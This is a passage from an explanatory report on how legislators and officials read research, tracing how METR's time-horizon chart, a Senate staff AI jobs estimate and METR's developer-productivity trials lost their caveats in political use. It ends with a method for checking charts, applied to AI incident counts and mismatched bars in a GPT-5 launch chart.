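The 2021 emails went out a year before ChatGPT, when few legislators had a position on AI to defend. Schiff and Schiff found more engagement in states with less experience of AI legislation. A follow-up survey by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reported in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, found broad support for AI policy in both parties, though only 129 of the 7,355 offices contacted replied. They argue that this agreement has since narrowed as lobbyists became better coordinated and AI became linked to issues already associated with one party. The same emails might get less engagement now.

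### A map beside a story

The closest experiment to a test of charts on legislators used a map. In *How Narrative Focus and a Statistical Map Shape Health Policy Support*, Niederdeppe, Roh and Dreisbach (2015) surveyed 496 state legislators in spring 2012 about food deserts, poor areas with no supermarket nearby. Some read about Jason Footes, a real young person in Philadelphia trying to lose weight in a neighborhood with little healthy food. Others read a matching story about Philadelphia's children in general. Half of each group also saw a government map of food deserts across the United States. A control group read nothing.

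The legislators who read a story wrote down up to three thoughts. Everyone then rated several policies, including grants to help small grocers sell healthy products, from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support).

| What legislators saw | Objections per person | Thoughts combining personal and wider causes, per person | Support for grocery grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason's story | 0.46 | 1.13 | 3.10 |
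| Jason's story and map | 0.22 | 0.73 | 3.35 |
| Community story | 0.19 | 0.77 | 3.61 |
| Community story and map | 0.22 | 0.82 | 3.34 |
| Nothing | | | 3.24 |

The map halved the objections to Jason's story but had no effect on objections to the community story. Niederdeppe and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people can dismiss a single case as atypical and that a map shows the case is typical.

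But the map contains no evidence on whether living near a supermarket makes people thinner, so it doesn't answer the legislator who wrote, "I doubt the location of a supermarket is going to fix Jason's problem." Some of the objections that disappeared may have been of this kind. Legislators who saw the map with Jason's story also had more thoughts that mentioned only wider causes (1.33 each, up from 0.91) and fewer that combined wider and personal causes. The map had moved them toward the story's one-sided explanation, even though it didn't test that explanation.

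An advocate who tells the story of a hospital shut down by hackers and then shows a chart of rising attacks could get the same result. The chart would be legitimate evidence that the hospital was not a freak case. It might also keep a legislator from asking whether a licensing law would have prevented the attack, which the chart doesn't show.

None of the four groups that read a story differed significantly in policy support from the group that read nothing. With about 99 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of nearly half a point or more, so smaller effects remain possible. Only 6.8% of the legislators invited took part, and 60% of participants were Democrats, compared with 43% of all state legislators.

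### A story that worked on the public and not on legislators

In fall 2019, researchers gave messages about childcare to the general public and to state legislators. A story in favor of state spending on childcare raised support among the public, regardless of party. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) reports the legislators' results.

The 623 legislators read a plain argument for the spending, a story, both, or nothing. The story followed Alisha and Jason, a couple in Denver who couldn't find affordable care for their two children. It did not raise support for the policies. On a seven-point scale, legislators who read it were also 0.36 points less willing than those who read nothing to discuss the policies with colleagues, introduce them for debate or ask staff for a brief.

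That result is only just significant (p = 0.044), and the researchers tested several outcomes, so it would be weak evidence alone. But the beliefs they measured moved the same way. Legislators who read the story agreed more with arguments against the spending, by 0.42 points (p = 0.022). The story also reduced favorable beliefs more among Republicans than among Democrats.

Winett and colleagues can only guess at the reasons. Most of the legislatures had recently debated childcare, so the legislators may have been thinking of their own voting records. They also decide how to spend limited money, and many use stories strategically, so they may recognize the technique. Liberal legislators already rated their support for the policies above 6 out of 7, so it had little room to rise.

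An advocate who tested the story only on the public would have had good evidence that it worked on them, but would have been wrong to expect the same effect on legislators.

### Numbers that conflict with a position

Politicians' opinions also interfere with reading figures correctly. In 2019 Martin Baekgaard and colleagues published experiments in which 954 Danish politicians compared figures on the performance of two service providers. When the labels revealed that one provider was public and the other private, the politicians' views on privatization affected whether they read the figures correctly. Giving them more evidence increased the influence of their prior attitudes, although the researchers had expected it to correct the problem.

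A longer briefing may therefore not help with committed readers, who can easily pick out whichever figure fits their view. Someone with a settled view on licensing AI developers could do this with time-horizon figures, which differ widely. However, the Danish task involved an old political dispute, and many legislators still have no comparable stake in a benchmark.

At workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville asked policymakers, practitioners and researchers what effect they expected a development program to have, showed them results, and asked again. Participants revised their estimates more when the results were better than they expected than when they were worse. They also gave too little weight to confidence intervals, a bias Vivalt and Coville call variance neglect.

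Under the formula for combining evidence, someone who is unsure of their own view by 2 points should move halfway toward a study's result if its uncertainty is also 2 points, but only a fifth of the way if its uncertainty is 4 points. A person who ignores the interval moves halfway both times. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 has a very wide interval, but it would affect such a person as much as a precise measurement would.

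The preference for good news is harder to apply to AI. For a development official, good news means that a program works. A steep rise in AI capability is good news to a legislator who hopes for growth and bad news to one who fears cyberattacks, so the same bias could push them in opposite directions.

Officials also respond weakly to the size of a program's impact. Mattie Toma and Elizabeth Bell asked policymakers in the US government how much programs with different impacts were worth. They calculated an elasticity, the percentage by which the stated value rises when impact rises by 1%. An elasticity of 1 would mean that value rises in proportion to impact, but the policymakers' elasticity was 0.33. At that rate, they would value a program that does ten times as much good at only about 2.1 times as much. The public's elasticity was 0.21, which implies valuing the same program at about 1.6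 times as much.

Toma and Bell also tested two aids. One showed two programs side by side instead of separately, and the other converted the total cost into a yearly cost per person helped. The aids raised the policymakers' elasticity by 0.20, so that they would value a program with ten times the impact about 3.4 times as much. This is a reason to print METR's working week next to OpenAI's two hours in a briefing on AI, since an official who sees only one of these numbers has little sense of whether it is large.

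### From one briefing to a vote

Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, ran field experiments inside a state legislature, where he could observe whether legislators put their names to bills instead of relying on what officials say in surveys. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), he randomly assigned policy research on pending proposals to legislators. *Legislating while Learning* (2018) combines work on briefings with experiments on group discussion and on cues, meaning the positions of close colleagues.

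On average, information increased legislators' support for bills. Zelizer argues that legislators hesitate to back a proposal they don't understand, and that research reduces their uncertainty. Information had the most influence on support for bills that legislators already leaned toward ideologically. Group discussion appeared to reduce the partisan divide in support for bills.

An organization that explains its own bill therefore gains something even if its explanation is completely fair. A chart of AI capabilities, however, gives a legislator information about the technology and almost none about what a particular bill would do, so Zelizer's results apply more directly to the memo that accompanies a bill than to the chart at the top of that memo.

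Cues from colleagues determined far more positions than earlier studies had suggested, and a briefing combined with a cue had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Many legislators may therefore hear about an AI chart only through a colleague's one-sentence account, without seeing its axis, caption or error bars. This also complicates experiments, because legislators who see a chart may tell those who don't about it, and comparing the two groups then understates the chart's effect. Purtle's team assigned whole states to experimental conditions to avoid this problem.

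Legislators are also short of time. In 1971 the Texas House unanimously passed a resolution praising Albert DeSalvo, the Boston Strangler, for his work in "population control and applied psychology". The member who proposed it did so as a prank. Zelizer pairs this example with US Senator Jon Tester's complaint in 2017 that he had received a 479-page tax bill a few hours before the vote.

Some participants in the childcare survey also seem to have hurried. The shortest message was 521 words, which takes a little over two minutes at a normal reading speed, but the median reading time across all the messages was 1.7 minutes, even after the researchers excluded anyone who spent under 20 seconds. More than a third of participants took over an hour to finish the survey, in many cases because they put it aside and came back days later. Readers like these are unlikely to notice a caveat in a footnote.

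Staff often read material before the legislator does. Purtle's team could not tell whether legislators or their staff had opened the emails, and a tenth of the people who completed the food-desert survey were staff, although the invitations had gone to legislators. *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers*, a systematic review, describes a study in which staff preferred to use and share briefs built on stories, while legislators were more likely to use and share briefs built on statistics. If that holds generally, staff who choose what the legislator sees tend to keep the stories and leave out the data the legislator would have been more likely to use.

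Averages can also hide opposite preferences. *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers*, another review, reports a study in which policymakers rated their likelihood of using a brief at 3.3 to 3.4 out of 5, whether it focused on data or a story. In *Effectively communicating with local policymakers*, a randomized trial on obesity, local officials responded similarly to briefs based on a story, on risk or on a mixture, though they reported a stronger emotional response to the story. These ratings don't show that anyone later used the briefs.

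Some legislatures meet for only about a month a year, while others have many full-time staff. The better-equipped legislatures engaged more with the AI emails of 2021, so the outreach worked least well where legislators had the fewest other sources of information. Schiff and Schiff call this a dilemma for anyone trying to inform legislators. Part-time legislators may also be easier to persuade with a chart if they have no policy analyst to ask what the vertical axis means.

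### What studies of the public can stand in for

None of these experiments showed a legislator or regulator a chart of AI capabilities or risks. The 2021 emails were about AI but tested types of message, and the map was a statistical graphic about food. Other work on officials and AI is about their preferences, such as a 2025 experiment, listed in Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae*, on how members of South Korea's National Assembly want AI governed. Any estimate of how lawmakers read the time-horizon chart has to combine studies of other people with studies of other topics.

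Some effects found in the public should at least run in the same direction among legislators and officials. Ecologists often misread logarithmic axes, which appear in their own journals, so officials surely do too, though how often is unknown. Both groups that Toma and Bell tested neglected size, but policymakers did so less. A chart's title probably also shapes what a legislator who is new to AI takes away from it, but has less influence on a technology committee member who has heard METR's staff testify.

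Effects on policy support don't carry over from the public to legislators, even in direction. The childcare story raised support among the public and, if anything, lowered it among legislators. A public survey in which a chart raises support for licensing AI developers is therefore poor evidence that the chart will do the same among state legislators. Studies of the public can't predict votes either, because a legislator's vote also depends on colleagues, party, budget and the text of the bill.

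The missing experiment could feasibly measure what legislators take away from a chart. In the 2018 title experiment, the share of recalled messages that favored the policy differed by 33 points between the two titles. An experiment that split 623 legislators between two titles for the same AI chart could reliably detect a difference of about 11 points. With only the 129 offices that answered the AI survey, it could detect a difference of about 25 points. Detecting a small shift in attitudes would be much harder because it would require roughly 1,400 people, more than twice as many legislators as the childcare survey recruited with eight reminder emails and three rounds of telephone calls.

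## How three AI findings changed on their way into politics

On February 25, 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, described METR's time-horizon chart to the US Senate in one sentence. Many legislators probably learn about research this way, from a colleague and without seeing the chart. Later in the speech he cited a staff report on AI and jobs. People who doubt AI's abilities like to cite a METR trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. People shortened all three findings as they passed them on, and usually dropped a condition each time.

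### Seven months, without the conditions

Citing METR, Sanders told senators that the length of tasks "AI can complete is doubling roughly every 7 months", according to the Congressional Record (2026).

Sanders left out three conditions that Nguyen and Fithian include in the phrase "human completion time of software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability". Without "software", a listener may think of a nurse's or a lawyer's tasks. Without the 50%, "can complete" sounds like something an employer could rely on. Without the reference to human time, "length" could mean how long the AI works.

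The rate was also out of date. Sanders gave seven months as the current doubling time, but that was METR's figure for the whole period since 2019. Four weeks earlier, METR had published a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. The previous August, Greenblatt had put the 2025 figure at about 135 days, compared with 185 for 2024. Doubling every 131 days produces 6.9-fold growth in a year, compared with 3.3-fold for doubling every seven months.

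The sentence therefore overstated the range of tasks AI can do and understated how fast it was improving. A speaker who wanted to exaggerate would have used the faster rate, so Sanders or his staff probably just took the best-known number.

He could have said, "According to METR, the software tasks that AI completes about half the time, measured by how long they take people, have doubled in length every seven months since 2019 and about every four months since 2023." That would have added about 14 words, or six seconds of speech.

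Just before citing the METR figure, Sanders cited a prediction by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the AI revolution will be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster. Sanders multiplied the two and told senators to expect "100 times the impact". A change that is ten times as big and takes a tenth of the time has 100 times the effect per year while it lasts, but only ten times the effect in total.

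People had started dropping the conditions long before the speech. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus complained in 2025 that METR's paper made no claim about tasks in general, but people posting about it on social media did. METR (2025) accepts some of the blame. In a post about how it communicates its research, it writes that many readers took the finding to cover all tasks, and that it wishes it had made the limits clearer in places such as its own blog post.

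On February 5, 2026, twenty days before the speech, *MIT Technology Review* published an article calling the chart the most misunderstood graph in AI. Kwa told the magazine that the caveats get stripped out. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) recommends the article as "particularly nuanced", so a careful account was available to Senate aides.

Fox wrote *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, a short explainer for busy policymakers, when Claude Opus 4.6 was the leading model. Fox puts "software tasks" in the one-sentence summary, explains the 50% success rate and human time in the text, and gives both the seven-month doubling time and a recent one of about 3.5 months. Fox also defends the focus on software, arguing that better programming helps AI companies build the next models.

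Even this explainer may mislead readers about units. Fox projects that AI will manage week-long human tasks in 2028, month-long ones in 2029 and year-long ones in 2031. If task length starts at 12 hours and doubles every seven months, those dates fit only when a week is counted as 168 hours, including nights and weekends. METR counts working time, so its month is 167 hours. Fox's week-long task is therefore about as long as METR's month-long task, and a reader who compared the two would think they disagreed.

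### From 15,638 tasks to 97 million jobs

Sanders also told the Senate about a "well-researched report" he had released, which found that AI, automation and robotics could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. He didn't mention that the estimate came from ChatGPT.

The figure comes from the Senate HELP Committee minority staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025). HELP stands for Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, and Sanders is the committee's ranking member, the senior member on the minority side. His staff explain their method openly, up to a point:

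1. They took the federal government's list of occupations, which had detailed tasks for 774 of them, 15,638 tasks in all.
2. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to rate each task. The choices were that AI and machines could not automate it within ten years, could do so with a human involved, could do so partially, or could do so fully.
3. They combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as heavily as supplemental ones.
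4. They converted the score into a percentage of workers displaced.
5. They multiplied that percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023 and added up the results, which came to 97 million.

The staff don't explain how they converted a score into a share of workers, although the total depends on that conversion. They also don't say how many points each rating was worth.

Suppose a made-up occupation, warehouse clerk, has three core tasks and two supplemental ones. GPT-4.1 rates one core task as fully automatable, one as partially automatable and one as impossible to automate, and rates both supplemental tasks as fully automatable. If "fully" earns one point, "partially" earns half a point and core tasks count double, the weighted score is (2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 8, or 62.5%. The simplest way to convert this score into job losses would be to assume that 62.5% of clerks lose their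 jobs, or 62,500 out of every 100,000.

That assumes companies will want exactly as much warehouse work as before. If automation made storage cheaper and companies wanted twice as much of it, they would need 75,000 clerks, and the loss would be 25,000. The ratings cover only what technology will be able to do, so they don't account for demand or for what employers will choose to do with the technology.

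In *Bernie Sanders' misguided AI jobs panic*, Pethokoukis (2025) makes this objection, arguing that automating a task is not the same as eliminating a job. He thinks the staff treated 60 or 70% of tasks as 60 or 70% of workers, but admits that this is a guess because their method is unclear at that point. He contrasts their result with a Goldman Sachs estimate that current AI might automate about a quarter of tasks in rich economies. The staff also cite Goldman Sachs for a prediction that AI could eliminate 300 million jobs worldwide.

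Programming is a useful test because companies adopted AI for it early. In the staff's table, 54% of software developers, or 920,265 people, lose their jobs. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that AI assistants and agents raise coding productivity, but that the gains do not fully carry through to software output or employment. With AI agents, work piled up at code review, where colleagues took longer and asked for more revisions. The results cover only the first few years of a ten-year forecast, so they can't refute it, but they are a reason to doubt that automating a share of tasks eliminates the same share of jobs.

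In *Senator Sanders’ AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Rinehart (2025) objects that such models are very sensitive to method. According to Rinehart, a small change in method once moved the estimated share of jobs at risk from 47% to 9%. In a workforce of 170 million, those shares equal about 80 million and 15 million jobs. The staff give a single estimate with no range.

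Rinehart and Pethokoukis also think the figure should be compared with ordinary job losses. Rinehart counts 4 to 6 million losses a month, or 480 to 720 million in a decade. Pethokoukis counts nearly 2 million eliminated jobs a month, or about 240 million in a decade. Pethokoukis's number is the better comparison because the staff were estimating jobs that disappear, while Rinehart's total is for "job separations", which normally include people who quit and are then replaced. The 97 million is about 40% of Pethokoukis's total, which would be a very large addition unless new jobs offset it.

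People who think AI is overrated also disliked the report. The newsletter of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 objected that the staff used ChatGPT instead of real data and didn't talk to the workers whose jobs were supposedly at risk.

Few readers could check the total, because the staff printed results for only 20 occupations, which together account for about 32 million of the 97 million jobs.

The staff do warn readers twice, in nearly the same words, that "no one knows exactly what will happen", that their analysis has "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT", and that it represents one possible future, in which corporations decide to push ahead aggressively.

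### How "could" became "will"

The wording began to sound more certain within the report itself. In the summary, AI and automation "could replace" the jobs. In the table, the column is headed "Number of Jobs Replaced" and the figures are exact to the worker, including 3,310,372 in fast food and at counters.

The press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, keeps "could" and mentions the "ChatGPT-based model" but omits all of the staff's cautions. It also changes the estimate to "up to 97 million", which sounds like the top of a range that the staff never calculated.

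Most headlines also kept "could", including Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) and *Fortune*'s *100 million jobs could be wiped out from the U.S. alone* (Fore, 2025). But both headlines attribute the losses to AI alone, whereas the staff had asked about AI together with "automated machines", which include much ordinary factory equipment.

Two articles kept "could" in the headline but changed it to "will" in the text. The Hill's *Almost 100M jobs could be lost to AI, automation* states that more than 3 million fast food and counter workers "will be replaced" and that 15 of the 20 listed occupations "will see more than half of their workforces replaced". The count of 15 is correct, but the staff did not use "will" in their forecast. The Hill's headline also calls the document a "Senate report", although the article explains that Democratic staffers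 wrote it. Sullivan (2025), in *The US could lose 100 million jobs in the next 10 years*, likewise writes that the report estimates AI "will automate away" the jobs of 89% of fast food workers.

The Daily Beast's *Bernie Sanders Warns AI Could Eliminate More Than 100M Jobs* changed "nearly" to "more than" in the headline but kept "nearly" in the first sentence.

A shorter version can keep the caution. The CHRO Association, which serves human resources executives, gave the report a few lines in its account of a Senate hearing and began them with the staff's own phrase, "Tremendous uncertainty".

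By February, Sanders himself was using both forms. He told the Senate that AI and robotics "could replace" the jobs, and a few sentences later said that the report "talks about the loss of 64 percent of jobs" held by accountants. A listener who missed the first statement would have heard a finding about accountants without "could" or any mention of ChatGPT or the ten-year period.

### The 19% slowdown

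*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 programmers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools, mainly the code editor Cursor Pro and Anthropic's Claude.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39%. The developers had expected AI to make them faster, and Time reports that after finishing they still believed it had sped them up by 20%. David Rein of METR, who helped write the paper, had doubted the trial was worth running because a speed-up seemed so obvious.

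In a 2025 post on communication, METR explains how it chose the title for its main chart. It considered "Developers Overestimate Speedup". The evidence for that claim was stronger than the evidence for a slowdown, because the interval for the slowdown came close to zero while the developers' estimates were far from that interval. METR also thought the overestimate was more likely to hold elsewhere, and feared that people would take a slowdown to mean that AI tools are useless.

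METR chose "AI Slows Down Developers" anyway. It had measured a slowdown, and because that result was hard to reconcile with its earlier finding on long tasks, playing it down might have looked like protecting a preferred view. METR expected the chart to circulate without the paper, so it put the developers' experience, the size of the projects and the number of people and tasks into the title and subtitle.

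Some retellings kept these details. Rogelberg (2026), writing in *Fortune* in January, gives the number of developers but also writes that the research "challenges the dominant narrative of AI driving a workplace efficiency boost". The trial covered one kind of work, done by people who already knew their projects thoroughly, with tools from the first half of 2025, so it can't show much about offices in general.

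Other writers misdescribed the experiment. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* describes a trial in which some developers received AI tools and others did not. METR actually randomized tasks, so it could compare each developer's work with AI to the same developer's work without it. Splitting 16 people into two groups would have made the trial much weaker, because one or two unusually fast programmers in either group could have produced the result.

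On July 24, 2026, the Chinese news site Sina reported the trial under the headline *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* ("Writing code with AI cuts developer efficiency by 19%"). The article correctly says that developers took 19% longer. Someone who takes 1.19 times as long gets 1/1.19 as much done per hour, so efficiency fell by 16%. The bigger problem is that the headline was outdated, because METR had published newer results five months earlier.

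### What the follow-up found

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, describe a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The estimates that METR (2026) published in February point the other way from the original:

| Trial | Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
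|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new recruits | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include zero. METR thinks the developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much faster.

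The trial had run into problems because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Some ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

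A trial can miss most of AI's effect if developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each by hand and four and a half with AI, plus two that take 20 hours each by hand and two with AI. AI halves the total time, from 80 hours to 40. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial shows a saving of 10%. METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on how much AI speeds up these developers.

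People soon misreported the follow-up as well. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warned of posts claiming that new METR research showed an 18% productivity boost. The posts used the estimate for the ten returning developers, left out the 4% estimate for the 47 new ones, and ignored METR's statement that the data were unreliable.

METR's own summary is a little bolder than the post it summarizes. In the *Progress Report*, METR writes that the new data suggest recent models cause "material acceleration", and then explains why the method no longer works. "Material" is a claim about size, which the data barely support. METR ran the trial itself, yet it lost some of the post's caution when it condensed the findings into a paragraph.

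METR (2026) has since surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they create with AI. It asked about value because people may take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped when AI lets them work quickly. But participants in the first trial were badly wrong about their own speed, so self-reported gains need caution too.

An official who heard about the slowdown in July 2025 and nothing since would be relying on a result that the researchers no longer expect to hold. One who heard only about the 18% boost would have a figure based on ten people.

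### What these findings influenced

Sanders cited both the METR figure and the jobs report in a speech promising a bill to ban new AI data centers, and on March 25 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced one. It is hard to establish whether either finding led him to the bill.

In the speech, Sanders proposed the ban "for all of these reasons" after talking about the power of billionaires, lost jobs and the meaning people find in work, teenagers who rely on AI for companionship, the loss of human control over AI, and the electricity and water that data centers use. He gave METR one sentence and attributed his fear of losing control to the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and other experts.

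*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the announcement of the bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, mentions neither METR nor the 97 million jobs. It refers to a race to eliminate "hundreds of millions of jobs" across countries, without giving a source. It cites as support the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development, and remarks by Elon Musk, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei about slowing down. The moratorium would last until there are safeguards for safety, sharing the economic gains with workers, electricity prices and the environment, none of which a time horizon measures.

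In October, the staff had already used the jobs figure to argue for different policies, including a 32-hour workweek, a tax on robots, worker seats on company boards and guaranteed pensions. In February, Sanders used it to argue for a ban on data centers, which the staff hadn't proposed. A forecast of lost jobs can make either response seem urgent, but it can't show which would work.

Some of the October proposals were older than the forecast. The staff cite a pensions bill that Sanders had already introduced. The Lexington Institute's *Senator Sanders’ Doom Campaign on AI and Jobs* claims that he appears to be using fear of AI to "jump-start his socialist economic agenda". The age of the proposals can't establish his motive, because a senator who sincerely believed the forecast would also have proposed policies he already favored.

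The speech is weaker evidence of the chart's influence on Sanders than Nguyen and Fithian suggest, because it shows only that he knew of the finding and thought it useful. A statement from Sanders or his staff that the chart changed their plans would be stronger evidence, as would a draft that changed after they saw the chart.

In the examples above, journalists and newsletter writers used the developer trial to play down AI. It is unclear whether any legislator has relied on the trial.

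Senators have also heard from METR directly. On September 30, 2026, its president, Chris Painter, testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. In his written testimony, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), he calls it critical that policymakers have "reliable, factual information" about what people have observed AI systems do. The hearing was about incidents rather than time horizons, but the senators could at least ask him what a figure left out.

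## How to check a chart against its data

Few legislative offices can question the people who made a chart, as senators could question Painter. But an aide with a spreadsheet and a free afternoon can check most charts whose numbers are public. The check has five steps:

1. Write the takeaway as one sentence, ideally by asking a colleague who has only glanced at the chart.
2. Name the quantity that somebody measured, and find out who measured it and how.
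3. Compare the two for overreach (the amount by which a takeaway goes beyond the data) in scope, certainty, cause, future and action.
4. Redraw the chart in at least one other reasonable way.
5. Test whether the pattern survives, first against chance and then against other defensible ways of analyzing the data.

The first three steps need only the chart and its source notes. The last two need the numbers.

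### A chart of AI incidents

The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), includes a chart of reported AI incidents. In the latest version, in Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), the count stays below 100 a year until 2022, then climbs to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Someone who glanced at the chart would probably write, "AI did 55% more harm in 2025 than in 2024."

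The chart's figures come from the AI Incident Database, an open collection, launched in 2020, of cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. People submit cases, many of them from news stories, and human editors decide which ones involve AI enough to qualify. The chart therefore counts only the cases that somebody noticed, wrote about and submitted, and that an editor accepted.

The takeaway overreaches in scope because "harm" suggests an amount, while the database counts cases, and a near miss counts as much as a disaster. One of the AI Index's examples of an incident is a wave of scams in which fraudsters used fake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to deceive many victims. Entry 1697 in the AI Incident Database concerns a former police officer in Costa Mesa, California, who reportedly used a license-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners.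 Few people who see "AI incidents" on a slide will picture a case like the second. The AI Index also warns that the coverage leans toward English-language media and highly visible cases.

The takeaway's certainty about the rise is better supported. If incidents happened independently at random, the 95% confidence interval for the rise would run from 32% to 83%, so chance alone is a poor explanation. The real uncertainty is greater because incidents come in clusters, such as a scam and its imitators. Editors also work slowly and keep adding cases to past years, so the most recent bar is probably the least complete.

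The chart can't support any particular law, but an aide could read the 2025 entries in the database behind it and note which ones a bill would have covered. At five minutes each, all 362 would take 30 hours. A random sample of 50 would take about four hours and estimate the share of covered cases to within about 13 percentage points.

### More harm, more use or more reporting

Cause is where this chart misleads most. The number of reported incidents is the product of three quantities:

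reported incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms reported

When most people ask whether AI is getting more dangerous, they mean harms per use, and a 55% rise in the product is compatible with very different changes in that rate.

| Assumed change in use | Assumed change in share reported | Change in harms per use |
|---|---|---|
| Up 10% | None | Up 41% |
| Up 30% | Up 20% | None |
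| Doubled | None | Down 22% |
| Doubled | Up 50% | Down 48% |

Some writers have picked one explanation without the data to support it. CloudTweaks' *Stanford 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) claims that the curve is "not an artefact of expanded media attention" and reflects the scale of deployment. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* also attributes the rise to AI's broader presence. More use is very likely part of the explanation, but the incident counts don't measure how much AI is used or what share of harms reached the press. CloudTweaks would need that share to rule out media attention.

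A denominator for AI use would help, but the easiest ones to find are weak. HaystackID's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index highlights rapid growth and widening governance gaps* relays that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years and that 88% of surveyed firms have adopted AI. These figures count users, so a firm where one clerk uses a chatbot once a week counts the same as a firm where AI agents process every claim. Firm adoption also can't rise much above 88%, while the amount firms use AI could grow tenfold. A better denominator matches the type of harm, such as miles for driverless cars, conversations for chatbots, and court filings for invented legal citations.

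Another approach is to ask the same kind of organization each year whether it had an incident. When the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders in 2024 and 2025, the share of organizations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both years. That looks more reassuring than a 55% rise, but it doesn't show that AI is no more dangerous than last year. Among organizations with incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29% and the rest fell from 28% to 21%. If the rest all had more than five, the average number per affected organization rose unless they averaged about nine or more. Firms also may not know about harm to outsiders, such as a scam that uses their brand, and the survey leaves out China.

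The share of harms reported is the hardest of the three quantities to measure. One method comes from biologists, who estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose one database lists 300 incidents, a second lists 200, and 60 appear in both. The second list includes a fifth of the incidents in the first, so it probably includes about a fifth of all incidents, which puts the total at about 1,000. This works only if the lists are independent. Two lists that both rely on news stories will share the famous cases, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Counting only deaths or court judgments is cruder, but officials record those regardless of how much attention AI is getting.

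Based on current evidence, an aide can say that reported cases rose by about half, and that use and attention probably both contributed. The chart doesn't show whether AI did more or less harm per use.

### Redrawing the chart

An aide redrawing the incident chart should first put it on a logarithmic axis. According to the blog of the security company RockCyber, the 2024 count was 56.4% higher than in 2023, which implies 149 incidents in 2023.

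| Year | Reported incidents | Increase in number | Increase in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 149 | | |
| 2024 | 233 | 84 | 56% |
| 2025 | 362 | 129 | 55% |

On the AI Index's linear axis, the last step is the tallest, so incidents seem to be accelerating. On a logarithmic axis, the last three points form a nearly straight line. Both charts are accurate, but they suggest different forecasts. Another 55% increase would bring the 2026 count to about 560, while another increase of 129 cases would bring it to about 490. Three points are too few to tell which forecast is right. The 2026 count will help, if the editors don't change their methods.

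### Bars that don't match their numbers

Redrawing also reveals charts whose shapes don't match their labels. According to datavis.ca's *The Lie Factor*, the statistician Edward Tufte held that the size of a graphic element should be directly proportional to the number it represents. In 1983 he proposed measuring the mismatch with the lie factor, which is the size of the effect shown in the graphic divided by the size of the effect in the data. An accurate chart scores 1. According to OnlineStatBook's *Lie Factor*, a chart that scores more than 0.05 above or below 1 is generally unacceptable.

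Tufte's example is a newspaper graphic of fuel-economy standards. The standard rose from 18 to 27.5 miles per gallon, an increase of 53%. The lines representing it grew from 0.6 to 5.3 inches, an increase of 783%. The lie factor is 783/53, or 14.8.

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in a livestream on August 7, 2025, it showed a chart whose bars did not match their labels. The chart compared models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model has to fix problems in real software. According to the labels transcribed by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*, GPT-5 scored 74.9% when it reasoned before answering ("with thinking") and 52.8% without. The older o3 model scored 69.1%, and GPT-4o scored 30.8%. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) points out that the bar for 69.1% was the same height as the bar for 30.8%, and that the bar for 52.8% was taller than both.

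To compute a lie factor exactly, an aide would measure the bars on a screenshot. The table is based on the assumption that OpenAI drew every bar to scale except o3's.

| Comparison | Change in the data | Change in bar height | Lie factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o3 | +124% | 0% | 0 |
| o3 to GPT-5 without thinking | −24% | +71% | −3 |
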